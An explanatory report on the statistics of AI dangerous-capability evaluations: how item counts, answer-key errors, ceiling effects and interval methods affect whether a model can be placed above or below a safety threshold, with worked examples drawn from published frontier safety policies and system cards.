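# How precisely capability tests can place an AI model relative to a safety threshold: item counts, wrong answer keys and ceiling effects

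## How a test score becomes a decision about safeguards

A dangerous-capability test is a set of questions or tasks that an AI developer gives to a model to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a new model, and the results bear on how strongly they protect it. Most of the large developers have written down how that is supposed to work, in documents that go by the name of frontier safety frameworks or frontier safety policies. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day.)

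Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Sixteen companies, including these three, then committed to such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The three early frameworks cover many of the same dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and run without human control, and the automation of AI research. A later edition of METR's report listed twelve published policies, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents from frontier developers.

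The core of a framework is a conditional promise, which Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. If a model exceeds a stated level of dangerous ability, the capability threshold, the company must put stricter safeguards around it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were already in place. Somebody therefore has to judge which side of the threshold a new model is on, and that judgement is the trigger decision. Anthropic's current policy adds regular reports on the overall risk from all of its models, but the company still tests individual models against the thresholds. OpenAI made a trigger decision in September 2026, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its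 model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

Stronger safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and replies as they happen, along with limits on who may use the model and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. But classifiers block some harmless work too, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. So a developer has a reason to judge correctly which models need these safeguards, rather than applying all of them to every model.

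### From words to a number

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, while new kinds fall under a separate threshold, CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it could "significantly help" people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage and to use them. "Significantly" has no unit of measurement, and nobody can run the real experiment of having people try to make and use such weapons. The company therefore has to pick tasks that stand in for the danger and decide what score on them would be worrying.

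Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the tasks and gives the numbers. Three automated tests are relevant to CB-1. The first consists of two long virology tasks in which the model must plan the acquisition of a pathogen from end to end. The second, the Virology Capabilities Test, is a multiple-choice exam with images. In the third, the model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders.

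| Test | Score Anthropic treats as notable | Score of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 or more, the average of human experts | 0.58 |
| DNA screening evasion | all 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | all 5 criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |

A trigger line is a test score chosen to stand for a capability threshold. The numbers in the middle column are the closest published equivalent, but Anthropic calls them "benchmarks of notable capability" and attaches no automatic consequence to them, so the decision depends heavily on judgement. Mythos 5.1 exceeded one of these numbers by a hundredth, scored more than twice as high as the human experts on another test, and fell far short of the number for DNA screening. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross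 CB-1 and treated it as though it had. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same conclusion and treatment for that model.

For some thresholds, the number that would trigger them is harder to find. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have triggered it. Without a trigger line stated in advance, an outsider cannot tell how close the model came or whether a more precise test would have changed the decision.

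The process starts with a threshold stated in words, which is turned into a set of tasks and a trigger score. The model's score on a sample of those tasks is then used to decide whether the trigger has been met. This process can fail before anyone computes a score, because the tasks may be poor stand-ins for the threshold. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test partly because it doubts that a high score would mean a biologically viable design. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the general point that if a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, a tester can predict a similar result on other questions from that set, but the problems attackers face do not come from that set.

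Barnett and Thiergart also point out that testers may fail to get a model's best work out of it. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. This is a serious objection to anyone who wants to show that a model is safe, but it leaves room for the narrower claim that the model performs below a certain level on tasks of this kind when testers put this much effort into drawing out its abilities.

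The discussion below addresses that narrower claim. It takes the choice of tasks and the testers' effort as given, and examines how precisely a score can place a model relative to a safety threshold and what a developer can decide from that score. A precise score is worth little if the tasks are badly chosen, but even well-chosen tasks do not help much if the score could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold.

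### Why the tests are small

A longer test can make a score more precise, but each question on these tests needs one expert to write it and another to check the answer. Anthropic developed its two long virology tasks with three outside organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. SecureBio also built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged about 22% on that test, which suggests that few people could confidently judge the answers across all of it.

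Human comparison scores are just as slow to collect. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has tested 57 people since 2018 on a task that measures skill at modelling and designing RNA sequences, which bears on CB-2. These people were recruited from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Exercises with live participants are even smaller. Anthropic ran one for Mythos 5.1 in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours.

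Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find, because outsiders, who often catch mistakes in public tests, cannot check it. But publishing a worked question on how to get a pathogen's DNA past a screening system could help someone trying to do that, and Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting parts of its published risk reports. Even a harmless question becomes less useful once it is public, because its answer may end up in the text developers use to train the next model. Dyno has kept its sequences unpublished, and Anthropic cites this as a reason to be confident that no model has seen them.

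Many of the newer tests also take a lot of computing time, because they are agent tasks, in which the model works by itself for hours with tools and a computer instead of answering a question. In one Anthropic test, the model predicts whether modified virus shells will assemble properly. Each attempt may take up to 24 hours on a dedicated high-end processor, and Anthropic made eight attempts under each of five set-ups, for a total of up to 960 processor-hours for one model on one task. The task includes 1,000 virus sequences, but they all involve the same kind of question about the same kind of virus. The forty runs therefore give a firm idea of how well the model does on this task and almost none of how it would do on a different one.

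Developers could use larger, more realistic studies, but Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial, reported that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. A decision about whether to trigger safeguards usually cannot wait that long, so it depends largely on tests that a company can finish in the weeks before a release.

### An invented test

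Real tests have partial credit, repeated attempts and several scoring rules, which make it harder to see how precision works, so most of the numbers from here on concern an invented test with none of these. A developer worries that its new model could coach a novice through making a known pathogen. It hires experts to write 100 questions, marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and sets the trigger line at 80% correct. If the model's ability is at or above that line, the developer will add the stronger safeguards; otherwise, it will use the ordinary ones. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and whether it is the right line depends on biology and risk and can't be settled with statistics.

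Each of the 100 questions is an item, meaning a question or task that the developer scores on its own. An agent task that takes a day can also be one item. An item's answer key is the answer or grading rule recorded as correct for it.

The 100 items are a sample. The same experts could have written 100 other questions, equally relevant and difficult, and the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower on those. The developer wants to know what share of all possible questions like these the model would get right. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that share.

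The developer can use the standard error to calculate a confidence interval, a range around the measured score. The usual choice is a 95% interval, which means that if the developer repeated the test many times with fresh items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the ideal score.

If the whole interval lies below the trigger line, the developer has shown, with a stated confidence, that the model is below the line, which rules the model out. If the whole interval lies above the line, the developer has ruled the model in. An interval that straddles the 80% line does neither, but failing to rule a model out is not in itself evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) faced a version of this problem in February with its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that "confidently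 ruling out" such a crossing was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

How often a test gives an inconclusive result depends on its threshold resolution, which is the smallest difference in ability near the threshold that it can detect at stated error rates. The possible errors are flagging a model that is below the threshold and missing one that is above it. A test with poor resolution can still easily separate a weak model from a strong one, but it may not distinguish models of similar ability. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' settings, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic did not think the changes reflected the models' abilities, which seems right, so a gap of three or four points on that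 test is too small to base a decision on.

Three defects can make a test like the invented one less precise. If it has too few items, the score depends heavily on which questions the experts happened to write. If the answer key contains errors, the developer marks some correct answers wrong and occasionally marks wrong answers correct, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. And if most models score close to the maximum, which is called saturation, a model just past the threshold scores about the same as one far beyond it.

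Anthropic's DNA screening test is somewhat limited by a small item count, possible grading errors and ceiling effects. It covers only ten pathogens. Anthropic says the automatic grading may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not yield a working virus. On two of the five criteria, every model in the comparison got the top score.

Adding questions reduces the error that comes from having too few, but it doesn't fix wrong answer keys or ceiling effects. If the experts behind the hypothetical test wrote another 1,000 questions with the same care, they would get about the same proportion of the keys wrong, and the developer would have a very precise score that was still distorted by those errors. If the first 100 questions were too easy to tell strong models apart, 1,000 more of the same difficulty would mostly be questions that all of those models can answer.

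## Working out how fine a measurement the decision needs

How many questions a developer should commission depends on what it means to do with the score. A test that only has to tell models scoring 40% from models scoring 80% can be short, but one that has to tell 78% from 80% can't. The calculation therefore starts from the decision and ends with the number of items:

1. Decide whether the test must rule models out, rule them in, or both.
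2. Fix the trigger line.
3. Fix the gap, which is the largest shortfall below the line that the test may fail to notice.
4. Fix two error rates: how often the test may clear a model that sits at the line, and how often it may fail to clear a model that is below the line by the whole gap.
5. Work out the number of items that delivers all this.

Statisticians call this a power analysis, where power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing it before commissioning a test, and writing down the threshold before any results arrive so that nobody can adjust it to fit the score. AI researchers have often skipped this step. The same work cites a 2020 analysis by Card and colleagues, which found that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tests, were too small to detect the improvements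 researchers reported on them.

The first step affects which tasks belong in the test. Anthropic once described a set of hacking challenges as "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without those skills was unlikely to give experts meaningful help with a cyberattack. A model that passes has one necessary skill but may lack the others, so ruling it in would take tasks much closer to a whole attack.

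Developers have often left out the second step, at least in public, although the later steps can't be done without a trigger line. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and complains that OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its mind. He makes the same complaint about Google DeepMind's biology and cybersecurity tests.

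### The undecided band

The invented test has 100 items and a trigger line at 80%. A model whose true ability is exactly at the line has an 80% chance of answering any newly written item correctly. The number it gets right follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, so a spreadsheet can calculate the exact probabilities.

This model gets 72 or fewer right 3.4% of the time, and 73 or fewer 5.6% of the time. If the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing a model at the line, then 72 is the highest score that rules a model out. At the other end, the model gets 87 or more right 4.7% of the time and 86 or more 8.0% of the time, so 87 is the lowest score that rules a model in. The scores from 73 to 86 do neither, and they make up the undecided band. (These limits allow a 5% error on each side. A 95% confidence interval allows only 2.5% on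 each side, which would widen the band to 72–86 plus two more scores, 87 and 88.)

The same arithmetic gives the chance of each outcome for models of other abilities.

| True ability | Test rules the model out | Undecided | Test rules the model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | under 1% |
| 75% | 28% | 72% | under 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 85% | under 1% | 65% | 35% |
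| 90% | under 1% | 12% | 88% |

A model ten points below the threshold still falls in the undecided band three times in ten. The test rules a model out nearly every time only if the model is at about 65% or lower, so the test's threshold resolution for ruling out is about 15 points. If a biologist thinks the difference between a 70% model and an 80% model matters, 100 questions are too few.

A developer could remove the band by adding safeguards whenever the score is 80 or more and leaving them off otherwise. Every score would then produce a decision, but a model exactly at the line would trigger the safeguards 56% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. More questions would not help with that model, but they would narrow the range of models for which the decision is close to a coin toss. Factories have the same problem when they approve a production process because a measured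 quality index reaches a set value. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that the chance of approval tends towards 50% when the true value equals the required one, and finds that such borderline cases are common in data on 880 manufactured dimensions. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) advises manufacturers to base the sample size on how reliable they want the decision to be, and not only on how precise they want the estimate to be.

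### What a smaller gap costs

For a model measured against a fixed line, the number of items needed is approximately

n = [(z_a √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_b √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]²

Here p0 is the trigger line and p1 is the line minus the gap, both written as fractions. z_a depends on the error rate for clearing a model at the line, and z_b depends on the error rate for failing to clear a model at p1. Each equals 1.645 when its error rate is 5%. The square roots measure how much the result on a single item varies.

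For a line at 80% and a gap of ten points, the square roots are 0.400 and 0.458. Multiplying their sum by 1.645 gives 1.41, dividing by the gap of 0.10 gives 14.1, and squaring gives about 200 items.

| The test must tell 80% from | Gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 75% | 5 points | about 750 |
| 78% | 2 points | about 4,500 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items, because the formula divides by the gap and then squares the result. (The numerator shrinks a little as p1 approaches the line, so going from a ten-point gap to a five-point gap multiplies the number by 3.75.) If an expert needs a day to write an item, not counting the time another expert spends checking it, 200 items take most of a working year and 4,500 take about eighteen years. Nobody is going to write 4,500 questions about pathogens for one trigger decision, so a test of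 this kind can't resolve a gap of two points.

Changing the error rates affects the number of items less than halving the gap does. If the developer will accept failing to clear a model at 70% one time in five, instead of one time in twenty, the test needs about 110 items instead of 200. If the developer wants only a 1% chance of clearing a model at the line, the test needs about 285. Making the dangerous error five times rarer therefore takes about 85 more items, whereas halving the gap takes 550 more.

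The formula is an approximation that works well when the line is not close to 0% or 100%. A designer should check the number of items it gives using exact binomial probabilities, and commission somewhat more than that because some will be unusable.

Some trigger lines are close to zero because even an occasional success would be alarming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the calculation for tests that try to make a model produce harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous tasks. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of failing 299 independent trials in a row (0.99^299). A clean record over 299 trials therefore rules out a success rate of 1% or more at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out 0.1% takes almost 3,000 trials. Kaur argues that when the required number of trials becomes impractical, developers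 should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests. The calculation also assumes that the trials are approximately independent, so 300 attempts at one task can't substitute for 300 different tasks.

### What to do with an undecided score

Suppose the model gets 78 of the 100 questions right, a score that neither shows it is dangerous nor rules that out. A developer who treats a model as safe unless it is shown to be dangerous will give it the ordinary safeguards, while one who treats a model as dangerous unless that is ruled out will give it the stronger ones. Both have the same evidence about the same model, and neither has made a statistical mistake.

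The default matters a great deal on a test this small. Under "safe unless shown dangerous", a model with a true ability of 85%, well above the threshold, gets only ordinary safeguards about two times in three. Under "dangerous unless ruled out", that almost never happens, but a model at 75% gets safeguards it doesn't need 72% of the time, and one at 70% gets them 30% of the time.

Which default is better depends on how bad each error is. If leaving a dangerous model under ordinary safeguards is 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, the stronger safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is past the line exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. That chance has to reflect everything the developer knows about the model, including how its predecessors did, and it differs from the test's 5% error rate. A ratio of 20 looks low for a weapon that could kill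 very many people. For a milder danger, the blocked requests and extra computing costs might reasonably outweigh the benefit of stronger safeguards.

The default also affects how hard a developer will try to build a good test. With ten items and a line at 80%, a model exactly at the line gets a perfect score 11% of the time, so even ten out of ten does not show at the 5% level that a model is above the line. The same is true of a perfect score on any test with fewer than 14 items. Under "safe unless shown dangerous", a company that used such a test would never have to add safeguards, whatever its model could do. Under "dangerous unless ruled out", the ten-item test would clear a model only if it got five or fewer right, so a company that wanted to avoid unnecessary safeguards would have a reason to pay for more questions. This seems to be a strong argument for the second default, even for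 someone who thinks the two errors are similarly harmful.

According to Kaur, early drug regulators treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until failures such as thalidomide led them to require trials with enough statistical power to detect harm.

AI developers' frameworks have leaned towards "dangerous unless ruled out", at least on paper. The older Anthropic policy allowed ordinary safeguards only for a model shown to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it commit to releasing a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable, and the Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for cases in which the data don't yet allow a complete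 assessment.

### Choosing the gap, and leaving a margin

The gap should depend on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer tests a new model every six months and each scores about ten points higher than the last. With a gap of ten points, one model in the series will fall in the zone just below the line where the test may fail to show that the model is below it, so the developer may add safeguards one model too early. With a gap of 20 points, which takes only about 55 items, the developer may add them two models too early. With a gap of five points, which takes 750 items, a model would fall in that zone only about half the time. A gap of ten points, with 200 items, looks like a sensible choice here unless adding safeguards early is very expensive.

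A model may also improve between tests, a risk that adding items cannot remove. A model whose true score is 75% today may pass 80% before the next test because the developer trains it further or users find better ways to work with it. The usual remedy is a safety margin, which sets the trigger below the score that corresponds to the real threshold.

A margin can also make up for a coarse test. Suppose 80% is the dangerous level, but the developer adds safeguards at any score of 70% or more. A 50-item test then misses a model at the dangerous level 3% of the time, compared with 42% if the cut-off were 80%. Fifty questions with a margin protect against missing a dangerous model about as well as several hundred questions without one. However, the developer will also add safeguards to more models that are below the dangerous level. A model whose true ability is 70% will trigger them 57% of the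 time, and one at 65% will do so 28% of the time.

If the developer expects the model to gain ten points before the next test, a ten-point margin leaves no room for measurement error. To allow for both growth and error, the developer would have to treat 70% as the threshold and then rule out a true ability of 70% by the usual standard, which on a 100-item test means a score of 61 or less. A model with a true ability of 60%, 20 points below the actual threshold, would pass only 62% of the time.

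All this depends on predicting the gain, and the record of such predictions is poor. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a model that had passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. In October 2024 the company reported that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish one, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. At the same time it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That probably improved the tests, but models can gain more ability in a longer interval, so the margin needs to be wider.

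Barnett and Thiergart think that buffers rest on weak assumptions. The gap between the warning signs and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that the ability arrives before the next scheduled test, or the two may appear together, with no warning. A margin estimated from past gains protects against ordinary progress but not against a sudden jump. A developer with several past models can at least base the margin on the largest gain so far instead of the average.

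### What the official rules require

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a particular precision. Under the European Commission's text, signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on model capabilities, and must apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after testing and for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and signatories must describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and gives no figure for its size or for the chance of wrongly clearing a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, although they must do so in advance and can't adjust it just before a release.

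The Code's appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, require tests of "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary gives "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical power as examples of how a company might demonstrate part of that. The Code gives no figures for error rates or item counts, though it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant one.

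The thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy include some numbers, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI. But the company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a reader cannot calculate how precise those evaluations are.

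Government guidance on testing tells evaluators to do the calculation but leaves them to choose the inputs. Nine national governments and the European Union developed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends power analysis and a number of items that balances power against budget, but it doesn't cover the interpretation of results, which includes the trigger decision. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft of voluntary practices for comment until March 2026. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A companion NIST notice, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of analysing test results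 may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

One provision of the EU's Code depends directly on a small difference in scores. A company can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant lightweight tests must be no higher than the old one's "within a negligible margin of error", and the company must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code does not define either phrase numerically. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two models that answer the same questions, so that some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. In its worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and even then the test would miss a difference of that size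 one time in five.

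## How many items a test needs, and what error bars to put on them

A test designer can choose the number of items to suit the decision, but someone reading a finished score has to work out the size of the error from the number of items on the test.

Write 1 for an item the model gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong, and let p be the model's true ability as a fraction. The score on a single item then misses p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared miss, which statisticians call the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add, so the total over n items has a variance of np(1 − p) and the average has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

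standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so testers put the measured score in its place. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that gets 80% right:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 points | ± 16 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points | ± 11 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ± 8 points |
| 300 | 2.3 points | ± 4.5 points |
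| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ± 2.5 points |

At 50% correct, the intervals are a quarter wider than these. If the items carry partial credit, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. Miller points out that the Llama 3 report also used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

### Running the same questions again

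Developers who can't afford more questions often run the ones they have several times. This helps, up to a limit that Miller works out by splitting the variance in two. Let V be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next. Let W be the variance within questions, meaning how much its result on the same question changes from one attempt to the next. With K attempts at each of n questions,

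variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n

More attempts shrink W/K towards zero and leave V alone. Only more questions reduce the part that comes from V.

How much rerunning the test helps depends on the model. If a model scores 80% on the invented test because it always solves the same 80 questions and never solves the other 20, W is zero and reruns add nothing. If it has an 80% chance on every question, V is zero and another attempt at an old question is as useful as a new question. Miller's worked example lies between these cases. The chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, so a 100-item test of this kind can never be more precise than a 300-item test run once, however often it is rerun.

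Counting repeated attempts at the same question as new items makes the error bars too small. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), gives results on SecureBio's 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Reflection AI ran each of 13 models through the test three times and pooled the attempts. At a score of 60%, treating the 300 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points, while 100 single attempts would give 4.9. The right figure is somewhere between the two. Beam came first with 61%, but the next four models scored between 60% and 60.7%, so its first place means very little. All 13 models beat the reference score for human experts, 31%, by at least 17 points, which is more than any reasonable error bar could explain.

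Some testers instead turn down the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Miller advises against this. In the example above, if the questions are true-or-false, a model at zero temperature always gives the answer it thinks likelier, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single attempt stays at 1/4. The score is no more precise than before, and the tester can no longer make it more precise by rerunning the questions.

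### Questions that come in groups

Experts often write several questions about one experiment, and a model that makes a mistake about the experiment will tend to get them all wrong. Such questions are not independent, so the simple formula gives error bars that are too small.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists use for surveys of people from the same household or school. The calculation takes every pair of questions in the same group, multiplies their distances from the average score, and adds these products to the variance. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller tried it with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the simple formula. Because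 the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, an error three times as large means those questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

A designer has no results to put into that calculation yet, and can use a rougher rule that Kaur applies to red-team prompts:

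effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If the invented test's 100 questions came as 20 scenarios of five questions each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much precision as 45 independent questions, and the interval would grow from ±8 points to ±12. Dangerous-capability tests do have this structure. SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 questions in 46 scenarios, according to Reflection AI. If the correlation were 0.5, those 96 would be equivalent to about 62 independent questions. Writing one question about each of many experiments would usually take less work for the same precision than writing five about each of a few, unless most of the work is in setting up the scenario.

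Testers also have to decide what counts as a group, which isn't always obvious. Two questions about different experiments may concern the same virus, or come from the same expert with the same blind spots. In red-teaming, where people try to get harmful help out of a model, the groups can be very large. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred requests, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out only one trial.

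### Comparing with a model already judged

A developer that judged its last model to be below the threshold can sometimes ask whether the new model is more capable than that one, instead of whether it is above 80%. The first question is easier to answer precisely than the second if both models take the same test.

The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. Miller expects it to be positive even for unrelated models, since they tend to find the same questions hard, and so calls the gain in precision "free".

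Suppose the old model got 76 of the 100 questions right and the new one got 84. The new model solved 12 that the old one missed, and missed 4 that the old one solved. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the eight-point difference is 5.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3 to 19. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error to 3.9 points and narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 15.7. The developer needs to keep both models' results on each item, because the paired standard error can't be calculated from the two overall scores.

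If a developer compares each new model only with its predecessor, gains that are each too small to detect can add up to a large one. The developer should instead compare every new model with the same reference model, ideally one that has been through more expensive testing, such as trials with human participants.

### Small tests

The paired interval in that example just excludes zero, but an exact calculation misses the usual 5% standard. The models disagreed on 16 questions. If they were equally able, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would happen 7.7% of the time. The two methods differ because the formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few results or when scores are near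 0% or 100%.

The formula fails most clearly on a perfect score. Reflection AI tested 13 models on designing DNA fragments for ten target sequences, and 11 of them solved all ten at least once in three tries. For 10 out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/10), which is zero, and an interval from 100% to 100%. The exact 95% interval starts at 69%, because a model that solves 69% of such targets has a 2.5% chance of solving ten in a row.

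In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the usual intervals miss a model's true ability. They drew 100 true abilities at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 tests. Because they knew the true ability behind each test, they could check whether each interval contained it. On the smaller tests, both normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true ability much less often than their stated rates. Bootstrap intervals are made by redrawing the recorded answers at random thousands of times to see how much the average changes.

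The failure is easy to reproduce with exact binomial probabilities. This table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true ability, for the normal formula and for the Wilson interval, one of the replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

| Items | True ability 80%: normal | True ability 80%: Wilson | True ability 95%: normal | True ability 95%: Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 97% | 40% | 91% |
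| 30 | 95% | 96% | 78% | 94% |
| 100 | 93% | 94% | 88% | 97% |

The figures are slightly uneven because a score can only be a whole number of items. For a model at 80%, the normal interval is tolerable even with 30 items. For a model at 95%, it is bad with ten items and still misses the true score more than twice as often as it should with 100. This matters even to a developer whose trigger line is at 80%, because strong models often score near the top of these tests.

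The Wilson interval works better because it doesn't take the measured score as a guide to its own error. It considers each possible true ability, calculates the standard error a model of that ability would have, and keeps the abilities for which the measured score would be unsurprising. Writing p̂ for the measured score and z for 1.96, the interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

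If a model answers 97 of 100 items correctly, the normal interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, which is above the maximum possible score, while the Wilson interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. At 78 of 100 the two nearly agree, with a normal interval of 70–86% and a Wilson interval of 69–85%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about the model's ability before the test and update it with the results. If every ability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong), which any statistics package can compute. This distribution directly gives the probability that the model is past the threshold, which is useful for a trigger decision. For a score of 78 out of 100, the probability that the true ability exceeds 80% is 28%, so a developer who wants the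 stronger safeguards whenever that probability exceeds 5% would apply them. However, the 28% depends on the starting assumption, and a developer who knows that the previous model scored 77% shouldn't begin by treating 10% and 80% as equally plausible.

The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true abilities from the same even spread that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with abilities bunched around particular values and found that the Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide on small tests, though this problem faded quickly with more data. When the purpose is to rule a model out, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. A third option, the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, is guaranteed to contain the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, and is therefore usually wider than necessary. It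 seems a reasonable choice where wrongly clearing a model would be very harmful.

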